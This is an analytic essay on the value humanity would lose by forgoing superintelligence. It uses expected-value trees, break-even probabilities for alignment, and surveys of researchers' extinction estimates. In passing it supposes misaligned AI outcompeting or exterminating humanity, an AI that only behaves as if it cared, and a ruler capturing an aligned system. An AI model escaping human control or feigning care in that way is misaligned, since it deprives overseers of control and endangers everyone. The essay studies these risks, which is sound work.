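# Choosing the Right Counterfactual When Estimating the Value Lost by Forgoing Superintelligence

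## What forgoing superintelligence means, and what an opportunity cost is

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks. Some researchers and campaigners want humanity not to build it, or not to build it yet, and to rely instead on AI tools that people direct. Those who want to build it say it might end disease, reverse ageing, and bring breakthroughs in energy and space travel. If they are right about even part of this, humanity would lose something by refusing, possibly a great deal. Estimating that loss means comparing two futures, only one of which anyone will ever see. The other is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under the other choice, and most of the difficulty is in describing it fairly.

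### Superintelligence, tool AI and alignment

There is no agreed definition of superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that uses game theory to ask whether states might agree to stop, defines it as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. The preprint adds that this is only the least controversial definition. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to build such systems, has used two wordings for its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers to AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement's preamble, reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence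 For Now* (thezvi), has "essentially all". A prohibition that starts at "most" would stop development earlier and leave the world with weaker AI than one that starts at "essentially all".

Some definitions of superintelligence assume that it can't be controlled. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an opinion piece, Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. On that description, a controllable superintelligence is impossible by definition, and refusing to build superintelligence gives up nothing worth having. Miotti may be right that such systems would be uncontrollable, but that is a claim about how they would behave, and it needs an argument. A definition based only on capability, like the one at the start of this section, leaves the question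 open.

If humanity forgoes superintelligence, it would still have tool AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes the fullest case for this path in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He grades AI systems on autonomy (how independently they act), generality (how wide a range of tasks they cover) and intelligence (how well they do those tasks). He thinks the danger begins when a system scores high on all three, which tool AI does not. A tool might play chess better than any human and do nothing else, or it might handle many tasks about as well as a competent person while remaining under human control. Tools would keep improving in a tool-only world, so that world would differ from the present.

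Aguirre also draws his line below superintelligence, at what he calls full AGI (artificial general intelligence), a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks, unaided, at or above the level of top experts. He uses "superintelligence" for systems beyond that, so a world that adopted his proposal would give up full AGI as well as superintelligence.

Alignment, in the narrow sense relevant to this comparison, means successfully making an AI system pursue what its developers or overseers intend. Aguirre begins with a looser question, whether AI systems will do what we want, and points out that "we" is ambiguous. It can mean the individual user, whom an aligned system would obey, or humanity, for whose good an aligned system might refuse its user's orders. Whoever "we" are, he finds three separate problems: working out what they want, building a system that regularly acts on it,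 and building one that cares about it. He compares a system that only behaves as if it cared to an employee who follows every order but has no commitment to the organisation.

In the narrow sense, a superintelligence that faithfully carries out a dictator's wishes counts as aligned. Alignment in this sense is, on most accounts, necessary for the futures that enthusiasts describe, but it is not sufficient without a further assumption about who gives the orders.

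### Who proposes to forgo it, and for how long

Strictly, forgoing superintelligence means never building it. Few of the best-known advocates of stopping ask for that. Aguirre sets no date, and allows that humanity may eventually choose to develop more powerful and more independent systems once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that any superintelligence built in the present rush would kill everyone, but they still want one eventually, however long it takes. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky, writing for both of them, says it would be "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would end once scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public wants it. The computer scientist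 Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

Some signatories nevertheless talk as though superintelligence should never be built. In the press release, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", and both objections would still apply if engineers learned to do it safely. Legislators have also taken up the idea. Miotti reports that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on September 8, 2026 that would prohibit superintelligence in the UK and oblige the government to press for an international ban, and that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have announced legislation in the United States. It still makes sense to estimate the value lost by a permanent refusal first, because a temporary refusal gives up only part of that value, and we need to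 know the whole to work out which part.

### Opportunity cost, and the world without the policy

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best available alternative that the choice gives up. For a worker who quits to look for a better job, the cost is mainly lost wages. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) recounts how the economist Armen Alchian used this idea to explain some unemployment. When an employer in difficulty cuts a worker's pay, searching full time costs the worker less because he gives up a lower wage, even though the search itself hasn't changed.

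The definition counts only alternatives that are available. The worker's opportunity cost is the wage he could have earned, so a salary that no employer would pay him is irrelevant. Ronald Coase applied the same requirement to public policy in 1964. According to an account of the new institutional economics on FindLaw, he held that showing a market to be worse than a perfect one settles little, and that the relevant question is whether anyone can devise a feasible alternative.

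In cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to weigh projects, the rule is to compare the world with a policy to the world without it. People often compare conditions before and after the policy instead, which can give a very different result. Suppose a town builds a flood wall on a river that is getting worse. Flood damage stays at 2 million a year for the next decade, but would have risen to 5 million a year without the wall. The wall saves the town 3 million a year, though a before-and-after comparison would show no benefit.

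For superintelligence, the rule is to compare the tool-only future, including whatever better medicine and science the tools would have produced by then, with what would actually happen if humanity tried to build superintelligence. Someone who measures from today's world instead credits superintelligence with gains that tools would have delivered anyway.

### A risky operation

The outcome of trying to build superintelligence is uncertain, and the usual way to put a single number on an uncertain prospect is to calculate its expected value. This means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

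Take a patient with a serious illness who can live ten more years without surgery. An operation would cure him half the time and give him thirty years. The other half of the time he dies on the table. (The numbers are invented.) The expected value of the operation, in years of life, is

0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15.

If the patient refuses the operation, he gives up a prospect worth fifteen years of life on average and keeps one worth ten, so he loses five. A relative who tells him he is throwing away twenty years has subtracted ten from thirty, as if the surgeon had guaranteed a cure, and so overstates the loss by a factor of four. If the chance of a cure were 30 per cent, the operation would be worth nine years, one fewer than he has without it. Refusing would then leave him better off, but the relative would still calculate a loss of twenty years, having left out the chance of a cure.

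The same reasoning applies to forgoing superintelligence, which means refusing an attempt that might fail, and gives a short formula for the loss.

A sensible patient cares about more than the average, though. The operation gives him either thirty years or none, never the average of fifteen. He may have a small child and want above all to be there for the next ten years, so that thirty years are worth only 1.8 times as much to him as ten. At even odds, the operation is then worth 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 of what he already has, and he is right to refuse it, even though it offers more years on average. The method still works if the calculation uses the value he places on each outcome instead of the number of years.

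The patient also risks only his own life, whereas an attempt at superintelligence would risk everyone's. Yudkowsky notes that, as far as he and Soares know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for the chance of a cure. Expected value calculations don't account for consent, so someone could accept every number in a calculation that favours the attempt and still deny that a company or a government has any right to make the attempt.

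### Demsetz and the nirvana approach

The relative's mistake has a well-known counterpart in economics. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow argued that a free-enterprise economy would invest too little in invention, and concluded that the best allocation would require the government, or some other agency that does not answer to profit and loss, to finance research. Harold Demsetz replied in 1969 with "Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint". He was willing to grant that markets fall short of the ideal. What he objected to was the next step, in which Arrow found the market wanting and gave the job to government without working out how well government would do it. (Arrow did discuss some problems with government near the end of his paper, as Demsetz admitted, but without revising his verdict on the market.)

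Demsetz called this way of arguing the nirvana approach. In a passage quoted in the Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), he says it presents a choice "between an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement". He contrasted it with the comparative institution approach, which compares real arrangements to find which copes best. *Alligators in Nirvana*, a speech by Peirce, a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, illustrates the error with a story from the economist George Stigler. The judge of an opera competition between two singers hears the first sing with some flaws and at once awards the prize to the second without hearing him.

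Demsetz thought an ideal could serve as a yardstick for every real option, and that the best option is the one likely to fall least short of it. In the patient's case, the thirty-year cure belongs in the calculation with a weight of one half. The relative's mistake was to treat the cure itself as the available option.

He traced the nirvana approach to three fallacies, and each has a recognisable form in the argument over superintelligence:

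- The "grass is always greener" fallacy is the opera judge's. Demsetz's complaint was that nobody can learn whether government would finance research better by looking only at the market. Likewise, a list of what a tool-only world would lack does not tell anyone how an attempt at superintelligence would turn out.
- The "free lunch" fallacy treats a costly remedy as costless. Arrow called it inefficient that people cannot sell off all their risks, and Demsetz answered that arranging such sales costs money, sometimes more than they are worth. A mine that leaves some ore in the ground because digging it out is too expensive is not an inefficient mine. Yudkowsky makes much the same complaint in saying that alignment "doesn't come free".
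- The "people could be different" fallacy assumes better people than there are. Arrow worried that insurance makes the insured careless and private investors shy of risk. Demsetz replied that a government consists of people too, who probably dislike risk about as much as everyone else and dislike losing elections even more. Anyone who assumes that the owners of an aligned superintelligence would use it for everyone's benefit owes a similar account of who those owners are.

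The charge is easy to make, even against Demsetz. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, argues that Demsetz's 1967 paper on property rights perfectly exemplifies the nirvana approach because it examines a single institution while claiming to compare several.

Advocates of superintelligence make the more familiar version of this error when they compare a flawed tool-only world with a superintelligence that does what it should for people who want what they should. But advocates of refusal can make the reverse error by comparing a reckless, accident-filled race with a tool-only world in which every country keeps the ban and the tools stay under control. Aguirre acknowledges that such a world would not come about by itself. His plan needs a public accounting of computing power, hard caps on its use, strict liability for developers, regulation by level of risk, and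 eventually treaties, and he calls the political will for these measures the "key missing ingredient". Critics doubt that the will can last, since each state gains by carrying on while its rivals stop. Roussel and colleagues reply that this depends on how bad states think a loss of control would be, and that above a certain point stopping becomes the self-interested choice for each of them. They say the conditions for that look limited at present. If they are right, a ban adopted today would be imperfectly enforced, so the value of the tool-only world must also be an expected value.

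## The common comparison and how to correct it

The largest claims about what humanity would lose by refusing superintelligence come from longtermists, who hold that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions. They reason that future people matter morally, that there could be an astronomical number of them, and that people alive today can affect how their lives go. Much longtermist writing on AI concerns the danger that AI will end that future. Some longtermists also worry that humanity will be too frightened to build superintelligence, and they tend to measure the resulting loss as the value of a successful superintelligence minus the value of a world without one. This best-case comparison treats an attempt as if it were certain to succeed.

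### An argument without a probability

The argument starts from the claim that a technologically mature civilisation could master biology, settle other star systems and make itself safe from natural disasters. On this view, almost all the value the future could hold depends on becoming such a civilisation. Humanity is very unlikely to do so without advanced AI, because the scientific and logistical problems, such as governing settlements light years apart, are too large for unaided people. Proponents need only claim that a good future is so much less likely without advanced AI that the possibility can be ignored in practice, not that it is impossible.

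In the alternative scenario, humanity forgoes advanced AI for fear of extinction. People live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as they do in the twenty-first century, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills them all. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. This stagnant world seems to fit the second part of his definition.

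One version of the argument values each future as a fraction of what was possible. The future is worth 0 if misaligned AI kills everyone this century, a billionth if humanity stagnates, and, say, half if all goes well. Compared with success, extinction loses 0.5 and stagnation loses 0.499999999. Because these losses are nearly equal, proponents conclude that forgoing advanced AI would lose an astronomical amount of value, and that even a pause is dangerous because it makes stagnation more likely.

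The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can simply choose success. Humanity can choose to develop advanced AI and find out how it goes. People who argue this way accept that the risk from misaligned AI is great. In their own example misaligned AI causes the extinction, so extinction is one possible result of developing advanced AI. Yet they treat extinction as a separate disaster, unrelated to the choice they favour, and never multiply the value of success by its probability.

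The stagnation scenario is also too bleak for a tool-only world. It holds welfare at roughly its present level for 100,000 years, which repeats the before-and-after comparison. "Advanced AI" in this argument covers any system that can make plans and act on them with an understanding of its strategic position, including systems well below superintelligence. A world that gave up superintelligence but kept improving its tools might well learn to deflect an asteroid.

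Still, the argument is right that refusing has a cost and that a world without superintelligence would remain exposed to disasters unrelated to AI. With these numbers, adding the missing probability of success shrinks the loss but doesn't come close to reversing it. If the chance of success is one in ten, the attempt is worth 0.05 on average, which is a tenth of the claimed prize but still fifty million times the value of stagnation. The conclusion therefore depends on valuing stagnation at one billionth, and the support for that figure is the sketch of the supervolcano.

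### Bostrom's permafrost

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), has long warned about the dangers of AI. But in UnHerd's *Nick Bostrom* (2023), an interview with Florence Read, he also said that it "would be tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence", because he believes all the paths to really great futures lead through it. Earlier in the interview, he said that existential risk includes both extinction and the possibility of humanity "getting ourselves permanently locked into some radically suboptimal state". By that definition, permanently refusing to build superintelligence would itself be an existential catastrophe if the world it preserved were bad enough.

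He had in mind what he called a "permafrost", in which AI becomes so stigmatised that nobody can say anything positive about it and a permanent ban sets in. He thought this unlikely, though less unlikely than a year before. He also considered the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. If humanity has to survive advanced synthetic biology, then molecular nanotechnology, and then AI, it faces three existential risks. If AI comes first and goes well, he expects it to handle the other two.

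Bostrom was not arguing for hurrying. He told UnHerd in the same conversation that the transition to superintelligence carries major risks and that the optimal level of concern was slightly higher than the level at the time. A widely noticed post by Jordan Chase-Young nevertheless announced that Bostrom regretted focusing on AI risk and now feared that the herd would crush AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, called this highly misleading and pointed out that roughly the first 80 per cent of the interview was about the dangers. Only the regret surprised him, and he found little in the disputed passage that people worried about AI would reject. They generally agree that never building superintelligence would be tragic, that there is some chance of this happening, and that AI could help prevent other catastrophes. Mowshowitz put the chance of a permanent refusal to build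 it above 1 per cent and, on a few assumptions, below 10 per cent.

Mowshowitz agrees with Bostrom that a permanent refusal would be tragic, but "far less tragic than everyone dying". He would rather never build a machine like the human mind than accept a very high chance that everyone soon dies. He would accept some risk for the benefits. His limit is above 2 per cent, but far below both 50 per cent and his own estimate of the danger if things carry on as they are.

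He also quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation that Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads. In 2022 Bensinger wrote that MIRI's leaders thought never building AGI would be the worst catastrophe in history and would lose nearly all of the future's value. These same leaders are trying to stop the present race to build it. Bensinger thinks society is far more likely to react too little to AI than too much, and that reacting too little would also do far more damage. Bostrom is less sure. In Mowshowitz's reading, the two differ mainly over how hard it would be to stop AI development, and next over how likely doom is if AGI arrives soon. Both already think a good superintelligent future would be enormously better than a world without superintelligence, so the size of that gap can't settle either disagreement.

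### The attempt as a tree

A fair calculation has to include every possible outcome of an attempt to build superintelligence. Suppose the system humanity launches is aligned with probability p and misaligned with probability 1 − p.

An aligned system can still be used badly, so the aligned branch divides again. Bostrom likewise separates the hard technical problem of steering an AI system from the question of where to steer it. With probability h, someone captures the system or uses it badly, and with probability 1 − h, people use it well. The first case would include Bostrom's example of a regime that makes itself immune to overthrow by using AI to learn what every citizen thinks.

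```
Attempt
 |
 |-- aligned (p)
 |     |-- well used (1 - h) ............. value G
 |     |-- captured or misused (h) ....... value C
 |
 |-- misaligned (1 - p) .................. value M

Forgoing: tool-only world ................ value T
```

The probability h is conditional on alignment succeeding. Replacing it with an estimate of the chance that someone ever misuses AI, aligned or not, would count some failures twice.

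To find the chance of reaching an ending, multiply the probabilities along the way to it. The good ending has probability p(1 − h), the captured one ph, and the misaligned one 1 − p, and the three add up to 1. The expected value of the attempt is therefore

p(1 − h)G + phC + (1 − p)M.

The first two terms share the factor p. What remains when it is taken out is the value expected if alignment succeeds:

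A = (1 − h)G + hC.

The attempt is then worth pA + (1 − p)M. By refusing, humanity gives that up and keeps the tool-only world, worth T. The corrected loss is the difference between the two:

**L = pA + (1 − p)M − T.**

If L is positive, forgoing superintelligence loses something, and if L is negative, forgoing is a gain.

The following example uses numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The tool-only world has a value of 1. A good superintelligent future is worth ten times as much, so G = 10. A captured superintelligence leaves the world half as good as the tool-only world, so C = 0.5. Misalignment means extinction, so M = 0. The probability of alignment is 0.5, and the probability of capture or misuse, given alignment, is 0.3.

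| Ending | Chance | Value | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned and well used | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Aligned, then captured or misused | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Misaligned | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole attempt | 1 | | 3.575 |

The best-case comparison gives a loss of G − T = 10 − 1 = 9. The attempt is worth 3.575 on average, so the corrected loss is 3.575 − 1 = 2.575. Humanity still loses more than two and a half times the value of the tool-only world if it refuses, but the best-case comparison makes the loss look about three and a half times as large as it is.

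### Where the overstatement comes from

The size of the error follows directly from the two formulas. Subtract the corrected loss from the apparent one:

(G − T) − L = G − T − pA − (1 − p)M + T = G − pA − (1 − p)M.

The value of the tool-only world cancels. Now write G as pG + (1 − p)G and group the terms:

p(G − A) + (1 − p)(G − M).

Since A = (1 − h)G + hC, the difference G − A is h(G − C). So the best-case comparison overstates the loss by exactly

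**(1 − p)(G − M) + ph(G − C).**

Each term is the chance of a bad ending multiplied by how much worse that ending is than the good one. In the example, misalignment accounts for 0.5 × 10 = 5 and misuse for 0.5 × 0.3 × 9.5 = 1.425. They add up to 6.425, the gap between 9 and 2.575.

This is Demsetz's complaint in algebra. The ideal is a superintelligence that is certain to work and that people are certain to use well. Refusal leaves a tool-only world, which falls short of that ideal by 9. The attempt falls short by 6.425 on average, so the corrected loss is the difference, 2.575. Anyone who reports a loss of 9 is assuming that the attempt has no shortfall.

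Because T cancels, the error in the best-case comparison doesn't depend on how good the tool-only world would be. If better tools doubled T to 2, the apparent loss would drop to 8 and the corrected loss to 1.575, but the error would still be 6.425.

The chance of alignment does affect the error. Keeping everything else in the example fixed gives the following.

| Chance of alignment, p | Apparent loss | Overstatement from misalignment | Overstatement from misuse | Corrected loss, L |
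|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 0.285 | −0.285 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 7 | 0.855 | 1.145 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 5 | 1.425 | 2.575 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 2.565 | 5.435 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 2.85 | 6.15 |

With p = 0.1, misalignment alone cancels the apparent loss of 9, and misuse makes the result negative, so forgoing superintelligence is a gain of 0.285. The best-case comparison still shows a loss of 9, and would do so even if the chance of success were one in a million.

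Even if engineers were certain to solve alignment, as in the bottom row, the apparent loss would be too high by 2.85, because somebody might still capture the system or use it badly. Misuse becomes a larger part of the correction as p rises, since only an aligned system can be captured in this sense. In the example, misuse accounts for more of the correction than misalignment does once p passes about 0.78.

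### The break-even probability

At some chance of alignment, refusing and attempting are equally good. To find it, set the corrected loss to zero:

pA + (1 − p)M = T.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(A − M) = T − M, and so

**p\* = (T − M) / (A − M).**

In the example, A = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 7.15, so p\* = 1 / 7.15, or about 0.14. The attempt is worth more than the tool-only world only when the chance of alignment is above about 14 per cent. If there were no danger of misuse, A would equal G and the threshold would be 10 per cent, so misuse raises the required chance of alignment by about four percentage points.

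The same quantities give a shorter way of writing the loss:

L = (A − M)(p − p\*).

With p = 0.5 this is 7.15 × 0.36, or about 2.575 as before. Each extra percentage point on the chance of alignment adds 0.0715 to the loss. If someone's estimate of p is far above p\*, a moderate error in it changes the size of the loss but not the decision, whereas if the estimate is close to p\*, even a small change can reverse the decision.

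The formula gives a probability between 0 and 1 only when the tool-only world is at least as good as misalignment and no better than the expected outcome of alignment. If capture is likely enough, A falls below T, which in the example happens once h exceeds about 0.95. Then p\* is greater than 1, and even certain alignment wouldn't justify an attempt.

The corrected loss also depends on M, the value assigned to misalignment. Zero is a natural value for extinction, but misalignment need not mean extinction. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post points out that a misaligned AI might spare everyone and leave humanity a tiny share of the future, so someone could consistently assign a 90 per cent chance to existential catastrophe and a 30 per cent chance to extinction. That would put M somewhat above zero. M could also be negative if the AI kept people or other minds in a state worse than not existing.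 With M = −2 in the example, the corrected loss at even odds falls from 2.575 to 1.575, and the break-even probability rises from 0.14 to 0.33.

Bostrom has since done a calculation of this kind himself. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He supposes that without it the average person has 40 years left to live. (Global life expectancy at birth is about 73, and the median age is a little over 30.) With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent a year, and 1 / 0.0007 is roughly 1,400 years of expected life. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it lengthens the average life when

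(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

This is the break-even formula with T = 40, A = 1,400 and M = 0. It gives p\* = 40 / 1,400, or just under 3 per cent, and a 97 per cent risk is the other side of that figure. Bostrom also gives a general version. If people die at a yearly rate m₀ without superintelligence and m₁ with it, and their lives have quality q₀ and q₁, the launch is worthwhile when

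x < 1 − (q₀m₁) / (q₁m₀).

Dividing quality by the death rate gives expected quality-adjusted years, so T = q₀/m₀ and A = q₁/m₁, and the condition reduces to x < 1 − T/A. This simple model has no branch for capture, so a launch either succeeds or kills everyone.

Bostrom avoids the best-case error by multiplying the 1,400 years by the chance of getting them. His high tolerance for risk comes from the size of the possible gain. If the medicine added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the same formula would put p\* at two thirds, and the acceptable risk would fall from 97 per cent to 33 per cent. He also criticises the opposite error of treating refusal as safe. The choice, he writes, is not "between a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture", since about 170,000 people die every day on the path without superintelligence. For the same reason, he rejects the comparison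 with Russian roulette and prefers to compare the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have bypass surgery.

Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are alive now. In an interview quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, he says that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", as has been the case for several hundred thousand years. Steven Levy of *Wired* objected that if AI kills everybody, nobody is born afterwards either. Bostrom replied that he was asking what would be best for the people who exist today. The same algebra works if future generations are counted, but T changes. For existing people, T is the 40 years they have left. Someone who also counts future generations would include everyone who would live in a tool-only world, all of whom would be lost if the attempt failed. They would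 also put a far higher value on success, so the threshold could move in either direction.

Mowshowitz's limit of between 2 and 50 per cent on acceptable risk gives a break-even probability, p\*, of between 0.5 and 0.98. The maximum acceptable risk in the standard example is 86 per cent. With extinction at zero, his limit implies that a successful attempt is worth less than twice as much as a world without one, which seems low for someone who calls a permanent refusal tragic. Perhaps he doesn't decide by expected value, and shares some of the reasons the patient in the earlier example had for avoiding the gamble. Or perhaps his refusal isn't permanent. He is sceptical that a society could lock itself out of AI for good, and a tool-only world that can still make an attempt later is worth more than one that can't.

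### One decision, made once, by everyone

The formula for L is based on two simplifications, that humanity decides as a whole and that it decides only once.

Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may arrive gradually, as developers improve their systems and release them into the economy in stages, though he expects the structure of his argument to carry over. It partly does, because p can stand for the chance that the whole process stays aligned. But that chance may be much lower than the chance for any one system. If ten generations of AI each had a 93 per cent chance of being aligned, independently of one another, the chance that all ten were aligned would be about 48 per cent. The overall odds would be better if people could survive early failures and learn from them, but Bostrom told UnHerd that humanity might have to get alignment right on the first try.

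Treating the decision as a one-time choice also leaves out the option of refusing now and trying later, when the odds may be better. A permanent refusal gives up that option.

Separate companies and governments make the decision, and what they stand to gain differs from what humanity stands to gain. Roussel and colleagues weigh the harm of losing control against the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy. Supremacy benefits the state that wins it, but another state has to lose it, so much of what makes the attempt attractive to one government would cancel out in a worldwide total.

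*a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger ones. The post adds that, worryingly, spreading AI safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk.

In the standard example, a ruler expects to capture the aligned system. The captured outcome is worth 0.5 to humanity, but to him it is as good as the best one, so he values alignment at 10 where humanity should value it at 7.15. The tool-only world is worth 1 to everyone, so his break-even probability of alignment is 0.10 and humanity's is 0.14. While the chance of alignment is 8 per cent, the attempt is worth only 0.8 to him, and he holds back. Then researchers publish a better safety technique, which raises the chance to 12 per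 cent. The attempt is now worth 1.2 to him, so he launches. For everyone else it is worth 0.12 × 7.15, or about 0.86, which is less than the tool-only world they had.

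## How likely it is that alignment is solved

The ruler in that example launched because the chance of alignment had risen from 8 to 12 per cent. Nobody can measure p that precisely. Informed estimates range from almost zero to 90 per cent or more, partly because people are answering different questions.

### Solvable, solved in a hurry, solved after a delay

The probability that alignment is solved depends on the conditions assumed. A person can consistently believe that somebody could very probably align a superintelligence given unlimited time, that developers who are racing one another will almost certainly not have done so by the day they launch, and that researchers would quite likely have done so if governments had first held the developers back for decades.

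That is roughly the position at MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they can build superintelligence. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China postpone superintelligence until the dangers are under control, potentially for decades. The proposal makes sense only if decades of work would substantially raise the chance of success. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that any amount of time would be enough, because he thinks nobody can keep control of a superintelligence indefinitely. Both he and MIRI oppose launching now, but MIRI would see never building superintelligence as a tragedy, while his view implies that nothing would be lost.

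Two camps that otherwise expect much the same future also disagree about the hurried launch. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters think the first country or company to build superintelligence could overpower everyone else, and an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters think humanity would lose control of it. Both groups expect rapid progress, but they disagree about whether the operators will have working methods of control by the time the system exists.

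Some invented numbers show how much the result depends on which probability goes into the formula. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that alignment is solvable. If it is, developers in a hurry have a 25 per cent chance of solving it, and patient researchers have a 75 per cent chance. Ignoring the possibility that developers get lucky without solving it, the chance of alignment, p, is 0.2 at a hurried launch and 0.6 after a long delay. With the other values of the standard example, L = 7.15p − 1, which gives 0.43 for the hurried launch and 3.29 after the delay.

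| Probability used as p | Value | L | What the result compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned at a hurried launch | 0.2 | 0.43 | Refusing forever with launching soon |
| Aligned after a long delay | 0.6 | 3.29 | Refusing forever with a patient attempt |
| Solvable at all | 0.8 | 4.72 | Nothing that anyone can choose |

Someone who says that engineers always solve such problems eventually is referring to the 0.8 figure. Using it to estimate what the world would lose by permanently ending the current race overstates the loss by a factor of eleven. The 3.29 figure is also slightly too high, because it leaves out what people lose during the delay and the chance that the delay collapses.

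### What researchers answer when asked

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI venues four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the fourth survey, from December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

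The best-known question is about the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces this 2023 wording, and Portfolio describes the newer question in the same terms. The median answer rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in the new round, and the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. AI Impacts pooled answers from 1,489 people to three versions of the question and found that 51 per cent gave a chance of at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave a chance of at least 25 per cent.

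The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. The mean is the better summary for the corrected loss because L is linear in p, so the average of everyone's L equals L at the average p. If the mean answer were the chance of misalignment, p would be about 0.82 and L in the standard example about 4.8. Even in the most pessimistic quarter of respondents, most would have a p well above the break-even probability of 14 per cent.

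But the answers don't give 1 − p. The question doesn't assume that anyone builds superintelligence. If a researcher answers 10 per cent, thinks there is an even chance that superintelligence is ever built, and thinks all the danger comes from building it, they must put the risk from building it at 20 per cent. The question also covers every way in which AI might ruin humanity, including a war fought with AI weapons or a tyranny that AI makes permanent, and some of that risk belongs under misuse (h). Finally, it asks for a forecast, so each answer already includes the respondent's guess about whether governments will step in. The answer therefore averages the risks of a hurried launch and a delayed one, with weights that only the respondent knows.

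One question in the 2023 survey avoids the first of these problems. Scher and colleagues report that 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI can outperform humans at all tasks.

Wording affects answers in other ways too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. In the new round, respondents put a 50 per cent chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave 2098 when asked when every occupation could be automated. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. The rise in the median risk from 5 to 10 per cent is somewhat more reliable, because it compares answers to much the same question, but another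 wording might have produced a quite different level.

The same review also warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts looked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, though that can't rule out differences of opinion within groups between those who answered and those who didn't. Portfolio adds that the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. In an example of self-selection, the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question before the event, giving a median between 40 and 60 per cent and a mean of 50.5 per cent.

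It isn't clear whose answers deserve more weight. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, which is a reason to discount the median researcher's estimate. But people who study AI safety mostly chose to do so because they were already worried, so their higher estimates aren't independent evidence.

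Some newer surveys are less alarming for this purpose than they sound. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, surveyed in several rounds in late 2025, judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. Its examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars of losses, and humanity would survive losses on that scale. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers a survey of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran in October 2026. Of these, 30.4 per cent thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 per cent thought it somewhat plausible. There is no agreed way to convert "plausible" into a probability, and 48.5 per cent of the same group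 expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

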